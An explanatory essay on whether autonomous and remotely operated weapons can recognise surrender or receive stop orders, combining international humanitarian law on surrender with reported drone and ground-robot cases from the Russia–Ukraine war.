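# Autonomous weapons, surrender and the end of wars

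## Two messages a weapon would have to understand

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple versions have existed for decades, and the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has led both countries to build far more capable ones. The law of war rests on the assumption that attackers can stop. Forces must spare an enemy soldier who surrenders, even in the middle of a battle, and must cease fire when their government agrees to end the war.

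Both rules get harder to apply when the attacker is a machine. A soldier might throw down a rifle and raise both hands as an armed drone approaches. Or two governments might agree to stop fighting at noon, and a weapon launched at 11:30 might still be searching for targets at 12:05. In both cases somebody has to get a message to the weapon to stop the attack, but the messages otherwise have little in common.

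Raised hands are a message from the enemy. The person under attack has no radio channel to the weapon and usually doesn't know who launched it, so the weapon, or someone watching through its camera, has to see the gesture in the seconds before impact, even through smoke or darkness. The order to stop at noon comes from the weapon's own side. Someone has to transmit it, because a truck on a road looks the same to a camera at one minute to twelve as it does at one minute past.

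The two messages also differ in scope. A surrender protects only the people who make it. The weapon has to spare a man with his hands up but may still attack a machine-gunner twenty metres away, so it has to tell them apart. In a stop order, a competent authority tells forces or weapons to cease attacks. The order covers every target in a given territory from a given hour onward, so a weapon could obey it without interpreting anything in front of it.

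The two messages also differ in how a weapon can verify them. A headquarters can load a secret key into a weapon before launch, and the weapon can then reject any stop order that lacks the right signature. It needs a check like this because an enemy under attack has every reason to forge a stop order. Jamming is the opposite danger, since it can block a genuine order. A soldier shares no key with the enemy's drone, so the only evidence of surrender is visible conduct, which anyone can fake. This is partly why the law forbids perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning a protected status, such as surrender.

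A weapon could therefore receive one message and miss the other. A drone with excellent vision but no antenna might hold its fire whenever a soldier surrenders, yet keep attacking after the armistice. If it had a reliable radio but poor vision, it could kill a soldier with his hands up ten minutes before a noon armistice and still stop on time.

### The words for stopping

Several terms for the end of fighting sound alike but bind soldiers differently.

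| Term | What it is | What it obliges a soldier to do |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | An act by which fighters show that they have stopped fighting and submit to the enemy's authority | Those giving up must stop fighting and not try to escape; their opponents must stop attacking them |
| Capitulation | An agreement by which a commander or government surrenders a whole force or country | Soldiers of the capitulating force lay down their arms on the agreed terms; their opponents stop attacking them |
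| Ceasefire | An agreed or declared halt to fighting, which may be local or temporary | Hold fire in the area and for the period it covers |
| Armistice | A formal agreement between the parties to suspend military operations, short of a peace treaty | Stop the operations it covers and respect any agreed line |
| Peace treaty | A treaty that ends the war itself | Treat the former enemy under the rules of peacetime |

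A person who has surrendered is *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". Prisoners and people too badly wounded to fight have the same status, and nobody may attack any of them.

Surrender is the only item in the table that one person can perform alone. In a capitulation, a commander surrenders a whole army to the opposing commander, who then has to send a stop order to their own side's weapons. A stop order needs more detail for a local ceasefire than for a general armistice, because it has to specify where the ceasefire applies and when it ends.

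### From remote control to free search

The opening definition follows the one used by the United States Department of Defense, under which such a weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view, shared by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, among others. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad because it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar and even landmines. A stricter definition can be too narrow. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The definition of lethal systems from the 2026 expert talks in Geneva is close to the American one, but adds that the weapon can attack in a way that results in loss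 of life.

A broad definition does no harm when the question is how weapons can be stopped. Landmines belong in the discussion because they can neither detect a surrender nor receive news of a peace. But the American definition does not distinguish weapons that a supervising operator can override, which it expressly includes, from weapons that nobody can reach after launch, which it also covers. The difference matters because only the supervised weapons can receive a stop order.

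Weapons vary in how autonomous they are, and some have no autonomy at all. A person steers a remotely controlled drone or ground robot by its camera and, as long as the link holds, can notice a surrender and turn the weapon aside until the last moment. Drone crews have taken prisoners this way. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad. Humans made the decisions throughout, but the Russians never heard the robots coming, and soldiers who don't know a weapon is there have no reason to surrender to it.

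Radio links often fail because both armies jam them. One remedy is a fibre-optic drone, which unspools a thin glass fibre as it flies so that the operator keeps control without a radio signal the enemy could jam. The other is to let software fly the last stretch. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone stores its image and follows it, even if the target moves and the link goes dead. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

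With a drone of this sort, the operator has to notice a surrender, mostly before locking on. Afterwards the operator can call off the attack only if the video still arrives and the drone still accepts commands, and the drone is designed to work without either. CSIS puts the range of target recognition at about a kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, which is ample time for someone to drop a rifle and raise their hands. Some developers report much shorter ranges. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A drone at the same speed covers that distance in 18 seconds. The software can also follow an image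 without checking what the person in it is doing. The institute describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

More autonomous weapons search for their own targets. People choose the area and the type of target, and the weapon finds something that fits and attacks it. No person sees the target beforehand, so only the onboard software could detect a surrender, and only if someone had built it to do so. People can call the weapon off only if it has a receiver that is switched on. Otherwise, the attack ends when the weapon hits something, runs out of power or reaches a limit its makers set. That might take an hour for a small drone and many years for a mine.

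Not every system fits on this line. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, describes networks in which a drone spots something, software places it on a live map, and the nearest artillery unit gets the notice to fire. Russia and Ukraine both say that a commander still picks from the options the software offers. Miron said in the Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, that outsiders cannot find out how far this is true. Even if it is entirely true, a commander choosing from a list may not be looking at the person on the ground, so a human decision to fire does not guarantee that anyone would see raised hands.

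### What is in use in late 2026

Drones now cause most of the deaths at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones of every sort, and people still control a great many of them. In Ukraine's National Guard, cable-guided models make up 70 per cent of the drones in use, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Ukraine also has several thousand ground robots, and Noone says the armed ones depend on operators working through Starlink satellite terminals. If Russia finds a cheap way to block Starlink, the pressure to make these robots autonomous will grow.

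Software that homes in on a marked target is also well established, though the share of drones that use it is hard to determine. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, about one for every two hundred of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. That count is now old, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in. McAuliffe judges that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones has not arrived but is plausible within a few years.

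The main change since 2025 has been in weapons that select their own targets. In 2025, CSIS found that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and in June of that year the Institute for the Study of War saw neither side using AI drones at scale. The institute did relay an observer's account of a Russian swarm drone that could detect, classify and select its own targets without an operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching it 30 to 50 times a day in test configurations.

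A much better documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them an 18-year-old student. A *New York Times* analysis, recounted in an Al Jazeera report in the Dominican Republic Post, called it the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Ukrainian officials found a small commercial Nvidia computer where the antenna should have been. Its software was unencrypted, and investigators could read the object-recognition code, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). The drone had probably been searching for propane tanks. People had decided where to send it, according to the officials and specialists cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*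 (2026). Without an antenna, however, the people who sent it had no evident way to call it back.

The evidence comes from one of the warring parties, and the press reports all rely on the same newspaper investigation. Still, a missing antenna and readable code are physical findings, which are much stronger evidence than a boast about capability. They establish less than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, since this drone was targeting a kind of object, and the people died because they were near it. It is also unclear how many such drones are flying. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of AI-enabled Molniya drones over the region, whereas The Insider and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both describe the targeting system as experimental. Both accounts could be right if most of those drones used AI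 only to steer.

There is less public evidence for a weapon that hunts people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 a swarm of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human involved in the final decision. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays the claim and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the self-guiding drones Ukraine has been buying, unless it applies only to choosing the target and not to steering.

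Other makers' announcements deserve the same caution. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up said that its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres, had flown its first autonomous missions against Russian targets, but the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was. Such claims are hard to settle afterwards because a drone that has cut its link may leave no video or operator's log. If a soldier had raised his hands to one of the ten drones at Chasiv Yar, there might be no record of it.

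## What counts as surrender in law and how it is signalled

A soldier who puts up his hands in front of a drone relies on rules that lawyers wrote with human attackers in mind. The oldest treaty rules still in force are in the regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907. Article 23(c) forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms, or has no means of defence left, and "has surrendered at discretion", which means without asking for terms. Article 23(d) forbids a force to declare that it will give no quarter, meaning that it will kill enemies who surrender. The declaration breaks the rule even if nobody acts on it. In April 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, faced questions in Congress after pledging that American forces were showing their enemies "no quarter". *That's Murder* (Zhang, 2026) reports that experts regard this as a war crime.

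The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is more detailed. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it. The United States never ratified it, but the ban on attacking people who have surrendered is also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Article 40 prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with such an order, or conducting hostilities "on this basis". The last phrase covers an army that follows such a policy without announcing it.

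Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, meaning that they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to fight. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article covers anyone the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Failing to notice raised hands is therefore no defence for an attacker who should have seen them. The Red Cross's restatement of the customary rule is less strict, because it mentions only people who "are recognized" as hors de combat.

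Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. It does not mention surrender, but under Article 41 a soldier who has surrendered is no longer a lawful target, so the two articles together require the attacker to break off the attack. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, a handbook for Ukrainian forces that use unmanned weapons, combines the two rules for operators, who may not attack people who are surrendering and must stop an attack as soon as the target turns out not to be a military one.

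Article 37 bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means exploiting the enemy's trust in the law. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain legal because they don't exploit that trust. It is less clear whether the ban covers a soldier who raises his hands only to make a drone fly past. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a broader view in its online casebook and counts any feigned surrender as forbidden perfidy.

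### Buchan's three-stage test

None of these articles sets out in detail what a soldier has to do in order to surrender. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, found that military manuals mostly don't either, and proposed a test made up of three questions:

1. Has the person performed a positive act which clearly shows that they no longer intend to fight?
2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to discern the offer of surrender?
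3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

The test is one scholar's reading of limited state practice, and Buchan calls the conclusions tentative. It is still the most usable account of what the treaties leave out.

Armies may attack soldiers because the law presumes that combatants are a threat for as long as they belong to a fighting force, whether or not they are shooting. A soldier who wants to stop being a target therefore has to overturn that presumption through a positive act.

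Whether an attacker can reasonably discern a surrender depends on the conditions of the fighting. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. In its report, the Pentagon argued that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes a risk, because the attackers may not see the surrender or may be unable to halt the assault. The Pentagon was defending its own forces, and its argument has the awkward implication that the faster an army attacks, the fewer surrenders it can be expected to notice. Buchan accepts reasonableness as the standard but argues that it also creates duties. A commander who has the enemy pinned down and has night-vision goggles or good binoculars may have to use them to check whether anyone is surrendering. Buchan would expect less of soldiers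 attacking at speed in the dark.

Surrender requires unconditional submission, so people who have surrendered must keep obeying reasonable orders after the first gesture, such as to kneel, lie down or stay still. During the Falklands War of 1982, the head of the British army's legal services advised that troops under fire could stay where they were and make surrendering Argentines come to them, provided this did not expose the Argentines to crossfire. If the Argentines refused, they had not surrendered. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, give an example from Mosul in 2017, where Islamic State fighters planning a mass suicide attack feigned surrender but refused an Iraqi demand to come out in small groups.

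### An easy case and a doubtful one

Jasutis and colleagues' guide, written for a Geneva centre on the governance of armed forces, includes a practice question for soldiers that is a good case for applying Buchan's test. Several enemy soldiers fifty metres away shout that they surrender, climb out of their trench, lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while others in the same trench keep shooting.

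The soldiers who climbed out have made every customary signal they could, close enough for the attackers to see and hear. They have put themselves at their opponents' disposal, and nobody may target them unless they disobey an instruction or take up arms again. The shooting from the trench does not change that, though a man who has surrendered may still die in the crossfire, as a wounded man might.

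An American strike in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 is much harder to classify. A missile wrecked a speedboat that US officials suspected of smuggling drugs. Two survivors climbed on to the overturned hull and waved while an American aircraft filmed them. More than forty minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley consulted a military lawyer and ordered a second strike, which killed both men. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025), an official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley had not seen the waving as a "two-arm surrender".

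Under Buchan's test, it is unclear whether the men's waving was a positive act of surrender, because people also wave to be rescued. A *New York Times* report archived by the monitoring group Airwars describes viewers of the video disagreeing over whether the men were surrendering or calling for rescue. A lawmaker who saw the footage told The Intercept that at least one of the men seemed to have used both arms. The attackers had time to look. There is no report that anyone gave the men instructions, so nobody can know whether they would have obeyed. Buchan wrote the test for war on land and warns that different rules apply at sea.

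But the men's legal protection did not depend on the answer. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* points out that shipwrecked people are hors de combat without having to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act. The official commentary on the Second Geneva Convention adds that forces attacking small vessels with few people aboard must watch for when hostile acts stop. Just Security also argues that the United States was not in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If so, the men were civilians. On Buchan's account, civilians who take no part in fighting cannot surrender, because nobody may attack them anyway.

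Baird Maritime's *Admiral* reports that Hegseth defended the second strike as the correct decision to "eliminate the threat". Bradley argued that the survivors might have floated to safety and gone back to trafficking. That argument would justify killing almost anyone who survives a sinking, since any survivor might return to the fight. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a UN expert has since concluded that the boat strikes may be war crimes. Whether or not the survivors were surrendering, asking how many arms they raised was the wrong way to decide whether to kill them, and software that looked only for two raised arms would make the same mistake.

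### Signals on land, at sea and in the air

Soldiers, sailors and pilots can't all surrender in the same way, and the customary signals vary in how settled they are.

| Who is surrendering | Customary signal |
|---|---|
| Infantry | Lay down weapons and raise both hands; a surprised soldier may raise both hands while still carrying a weapon |
| Tank crew | Turn the main gun away from the enemy and climb out |
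| Surface ship | Lower the flag |
| Submarine | Come to the surface |
| Aircraft | None that everyone accepts; suggestions include rocking the wings, lowering the landing gear, jettisoning weapons and announcing the surrender by radio |

The infantry signal has the firmest legal basis because many military manuals endorse it. The tank drill is advice from Jasutis and colleagues. A submerged submarine has no flag to lower, but it can give up its concealment by surfacing, which is a sign of readiness to surrender according to the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations.

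Surrender is difficult to signal from an aircraft. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol describes rocking the wings while opening the cockpit as a generally accepted signal, whereas Jasutis and colleagues find no universal standard. A pilot who stays in the cockpit can visibly lay down the aircraft's weapons only by jettisoning them. Baling out is legally safer, because Article 42 of the protocol forbids attacking anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and requires the enemy to give that person a chance to surrender after landing. The article does not protect paratroopers, since they jump in order to fight.

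Armies disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender, as most people think it does. In the law of war, it traditionally signals a wish to talk and protects the envoy who crosses the lines to do so. The American manual keeps to that meaning and states that waving one "technically is not a sign of surrender". Canada and Côte d'Ivoire give their soldiers similar warnings. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic teach that a white flag can signal surrender, and the ICRC lists it alongside raised hands. The British manual states that the flag's only legal meaning is a request to communicate, but that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during a fight.

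Buchan concludes from this disagreement that a white flag is not a legally recognised way to surrender. That seems too strict, since Article 41 requires only a clearly expressed intention to surrender, and a lone soldier who stands up in a trench waving a white shirt probably means to surrender rather than negotiate. The British approach of looking at the circumstances fits the treaty better. But relying on the flag alone is dangerous for both sides. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised one, and when a British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, enemy fire killed all three. The incident remains disputed, but the shots may have come from other Argentines who did not know about the flag.

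Retreating does not count as surrender. When critics objected to American attacks on retreating Iraqi troops in 1991, the Pentagon cited the 1950 retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, during which a heavily outnumbered American-led force defeated the two Chinese armies trying to destroy it. The Red Cross accepts the general point that retreating soldiers remain lawful targets, because they can regroup and counter-attack.

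A pause in firing is an even weaker sign of surrender, since soldiers who stop shooting may be reloading or waiting for a better shot. In wars between states, attackers generally have no duty to offer an enemy the chance to surrender before attacking, even one that is hopelessly outgunned. Human rights law can impose stricter duties when a government is fighting rebels in territory it controls. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee found against Colombia after police killed suspected members of an armed group without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender.

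The rule on silence has a limit, because Article 41 also protects anyone who is "in the power" of the enemy. Buchan thinks this can include people who have not been physically captured, if they are so completely at the enemy's mercy that they pose no military threat. An unarmed soldier alone in the open beneath an armed drone might then be protected without signalling surrender. Armies that regard retreating troops as lawful targets are unlikely to accept this readily.

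### Surrendering to an aircraft

During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents. The men got out, and the crew radioed headquarters that the men wanted to surrender. Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's answer: "Lawyer states they cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets." The crew opened fire again and eventually killed both men. The exchange became public in 2010, when WikiLeaks published classified American military logs.

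The lawyer was taking the strict view. Surrender normally ends with the enemy taking people into custody, and a helicopter crew usually can't do that, so on this view there is no surrender for the crew to accept. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), written by two American military lawyers, finds the strict view in the commentary on Rule 104 of the Oslo Manual, an experts' restatement of parts of the law of war. Some of those experts held that a surrender can't be genuine if capture is impossible, others thought the possibility of capture irrelevant, and an intermediate group wanted to decide each case on its facts.

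Articles of War describes the case-by-case view as predominant and cites the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare in support. Adam Roberts, a British scholar of international relations, called the lawyer's advice in the Apache case "dogmatic and wrong". He argued that people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly and unequivocally.

Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, a surrender is effective only if it is "feasible" for the opposing side to accept it. The manual gives the example of an anti-aircraft crew who fire at one plane and then put up their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. Accepting their surrender is not feasible because the second plane cannot land and take them prisoner. But the same paragraph of the manual forbids refusing a surrender because guarding the prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical. Jasutis and colleagues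 object to any feasibility condition. Article 41 has none, and they argue that the word "offer" wrongly suggests that the attacker is free to decline.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a lack of time to respond to a surrender with an inability to take prisoners. The pilot of the second plane may have no time to notice the raised hands and break off, and Article 41 already allows for that, because it protects only people whom the attacker recognises or should recognise as having surrendered. But under the Harvard manual, troops who cannot escort their prisoners to a camp must release them unharmed, and Article 41(3) of the protocol contains a similar rule. A guide to proving war crimes from the Case Matrix Network also quotes the Red Cross commentary, which treats wishing to surrender and being in the enemy's power as separate grounds for protection, so people need not be in custody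 to be protected.

The Apache crew understood what the men wanted and had time to get a lawyer's advice. They lacked only a way to take prisoners. That makes the strict view hard to defend, at least for states that have joined the protocol. Supporters of the strict view have a practical concern, though, because men who drop their rifles for a helicopter can pick them up again when it leaves. Articles of War prefers the case-by-case view partly because it lets commanders consider such risks. The protocol also provides some safeguard, since anyone who goes for a weapon or tries to escape becomes a lawful target again. The same dispute affects when a Russian soldier who surrenders to a Ukrainian drone becomes a prisoner of war.

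### Who has to make the surrender clear

The person surrendering has the burden of making that intention clear. An American military law handbook requires the intention to be "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal", and the European Court of Human Rights applied a similar standard in *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008). The case concerned Tamás Kaszás, who led a group of insurgents during the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and had a handgun hidden in his coat. When officers learned of the gun, Kaszás argued with the officer in charge and then drew it, and the officer's men shot him. The court held that surrender required him to lay down his arms and raise his hands, or at least to raise his hands, but he had done neither.

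Attackers want a clear signal of surrender because mistakes can kill them. In Iraq in 2003, men who pretended to surrender ambushed US Marines at least twice, and American soldiers became much quicker to shoot Iraqis who did not behave exactly as expected. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said it held so few Tamil Tiger prisoners because the Tigers had hidden suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, and few of his soldiers would risk taking a prisoner. They shot Tigers on sight instead. Fear of a trick can justify keeping a gun trained on a surrendering enemy and making him take off his jacket at a distance, but a policy of shooting everyone amounts to denying quarter.

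The attacker has duties as well. Articles of War notes that nobody has to presume a surrender when the signal is unclear, but the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 mean that an attacker who refuses to look can't treat the signal as unclear. Geneva Call advises Ukrainian operators to be more cautious and, whenever they doubt that a target is military, to suspend the attack until they have checked. If enemy soldiers try to surrender to the drone, the operators should use it to send them instructions where feasible.

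## Surrendering to drones and ground robots

Soldiers first surrendered to an unmanned aircraft in 1991. During the Gulf War, the American battleship USS *Missouri* shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, and used a Pioneer, a small reconnaissance drone, to direct its fire. Soon afterwards a second battleship, USS *Wisconsin*, sent its own Pioneer over the island while the ship was still beyond the horizon. According to NAVAIR's *Pioneer plots a course to the Smithsonian*, the US Navy's own account, the controllers flew the drone low so that the Iraqis would hear its engine and realise they were targets. Expecting more 2,000-pound shells, the Iraqis signalled their surrender with handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets.

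The Pioneer carried a camera but no weapons. Its controllers watched the video, and American ground troops later captured the men, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAV)*, an exhibition guide. Neither account names the person who decided what to do next with the ship's guns. Other signals were harder to read. According to *RQ-2A Pioneer*, a profile of the aircraft, every unit that flew the drone in that war saw people trying to signal to it at some point, "possibly to indicate willingness to surrender".

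### Surrender by appointment

Ukraine turned this kind of accident into a procedure. In late November 2022 its army released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to soldiers of the 54th Mechanised Brigade. Nobody had planned it, a Ukrainian spokesman, Petro Yatsenko, said in a December 2022 report in the Deccan Herald, but it worked well enough for the army to want more. Within weeks the general staff had made an instruction video for "I Want to Live", a government programme that had been taking calls from Russian soldiers and their families since September. The steps are:

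1. The soldier contacts the programme by telephone or chatbot and receives instructions and the coordinates of a meeting point.
2. The soldier arrives on time and waits for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors.
3. When it appears, the soldier keeps it in sight and raises both hands.
4. The operator, watching through the camera, moves the drone up and down to show that the signal has got through.
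5. The drone sets off in an unmistakable direction at walking speed, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.
6. If the battery fails on the way, the soldier waits for another drone and then carries on.

The up-and-down reply lets soldiers know that their surrender has been understood, which the men in front of the Apache helicopter in Iraq had no way to tell. The appointment matters even more, because an operator who expects a surrender at a known place and time hardly has to interpret raised hands. But a soldier needs a working phone, some privacy from his officers and time to walk to the meeting point, so the procedure is of little use to someone whom a drone is already attacking.

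Far more people have asked about surrendering than have done it. By December 2022 Ukrainian officials were claiming 1.2 million inquiries, many from people asking for a relative. Yatsenko counted 4,300 direct requests for information on how to surrender, and would say only that "more than a handful" of Russians had surrendered to drones. After a year the programme reported 25,000 applications and 21 operations to bring soldiers across the front (Shekina, *Ukrainian Intelligence conducts 21 operations across frontline, retrieving surrendered Russian soldiers*). A spokesman later said more than 300 soldiers had surrendered through the hotline, up from 220 the previous December (Bashynskyi, *More than 300 Russian soldiers surrendered by calling the hotline*).

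After two years, the programme had received 40,157 inquiries and said it was bringing soldiers over every two days on average, according to Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years*. That would be about 180 operations a year, compared with 21 in its first year. Either the programme grew very quickly or it began counting differently. None of these totals separates soldiers who followed a drone from those who came over some other way.

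The best figure for drones is from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, whose *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026) reports that more than 100 Russians surrendered with the help of Ukrainian drone units in the winter of 2025–26. *Over 10,000 Russian soldiers captured* (2026) reports that Ukraine had captured over 10,000 Russians in total by the end of 2025, and that 60 to 90 were surrendering in an average week. If that rate held through the winter, drone units had a part in roughly one surrender in ten. The ministry also claims that drones "eliminated" 88,898 Russians in the same three months, or fewer than 900 for each one who surrendered with a drone's help. Nobody knows how many of the 88,898 tried to surrender, so this ratio does not show how often surrenders were ignored.

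Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine's government and army want more Russians to surrender, and the companies that build the robots want to sell them. A video of a Russian walking safely into captivity helps all three, as does a video of Russia killing its own men as they try to surrender. They have no such incentive to release a video of a Ukrainian operator flying a drone into a man with his hands up, so such cases, if they exist, are much less likely to become public.

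### Capture by ground robot

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that drones and ground robots alone had captured an enemy position and taken prisoners, which it called a first in modern warfare. The position was a dugout in a tree line in Kharkiv region that Ukrainian infantry had failed to storm. A small attack drone struck it, and then a remotely driven robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance. Part of the dugout was still standing, so the operators were ordered to hit it again. As a second robot approached, two survivors held up a piece of cardboard with "We want to surrender" written on it, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

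The operators saw the sign on their screens and did not set off the second charge. It isn't public whether they decided this themselves or asked a superior. An officer then flew a Mavic, a small camera drone, down to the two men, who followed it and lay on the ground where it led them. Gwara Media's *Ukrainian brigade conducts assault operation, takes Russian troops prisoner* quotes the brigade as saying that the drones led the survivors to Ukrainian positions, where the brigade took them prisoner. Infantry then occupied the trees. The brigade's claim is therefore true of the fighting, but not of how the men were taken into custody.

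A case from January 2026 became better known, largely because of a misleading description. DevDroid, a Ukrainian manufacturer, released footage of three Russians surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. They approached it one at a time, took off their gear and lay down. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade ran the operation, near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* called the robot an "autonomous combat machine". But it is remotely operated, and its AI helps detect and track targets, according to Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*. dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* credits the robot's operator with the capture, so a person was at the controls when the men surrendered. DevDroid announced that the "exchange fund", the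 prisoners Ukraine can swap for its own, had been replenished. This implies that soldiers collected the three men, though the reports don't identify those soldiers.

A less polished account of a capture that same winter gives a better idea of the work involved. A robot platoon commander with the call sign Viter described it in a Ukrainian television interview, 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* ("They shouted so that you could hear it far away", 2026). Reconnaissance teams were searching a village when Russians opened fire and fatally wounded a Ukrainian soldier. The team pulled back, and bomber drones, small attack drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun attacked the Russians for five to seven minutes. Then the Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. A reconnaissance team was close enough to talk to them, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners. Viter thinks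 the heavy gun broke the Russians' will to resist, which is plausible, but people nearby were needed to arrange the surrender.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that unmanned systems had taken an enemy position on their own for the first time in the war, and that its occupants had surrendered. He did not say where this happened. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025. But the soldiers who went in to secure that position reported finding only corpses, so the dugout with the cardboard sign fits his description better.

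The biggest capture involving robots came that September, when Ukraine says it took more than 250 Russians prisoner during an offensive called Operation Vivaldi. Ukrainian forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and ran them from distant command centres. The CNN report *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video, which the network could not verify, of Ukrainian soldiers marching the prisoners through a forest in single file. Hunger may have mattered more than the robots. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the chief of staff of the corps responsible said the Russians were completely surrounded and starving, and that whole units surrendered with their officers, apparently on their commanders' orders.

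### Who has custody of a man following a drone?

A soldier who follows a drone may walk for a long time with no enemy soldier in sight. If surrender takes effect only on capture, he is not yet a prisoner. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American military lawyers, argue in their Articles of War analysis that he became a prisoner when he raised his hands and followed the drone.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the drone to a single Ukrainian infantryman sent to meet a group of Russians and escort them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they obeyed his directions. A drone operator can also check that the men are standing still with their hands raised, acknowledge them, and lead them to a collection point, all from a distance. The law sets no maximum distance between captor and captive. The drone doesn't need to be armed either, because soldiers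 can surrender to an unarmed medic. An unarmed drone can't stop a prisoner from running away, but Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte treat escape as a separate question from whether he surrendered.

The comparison is persuasive for the case it was meant for, a planned surrender with Ukrainian troops waiting close by, but less so when those troops are farther away. An infantryman can bandage a wound, share his water and shout to his own side to hold fire, and unlike a drone, he does not have to leave when a battery runs down.

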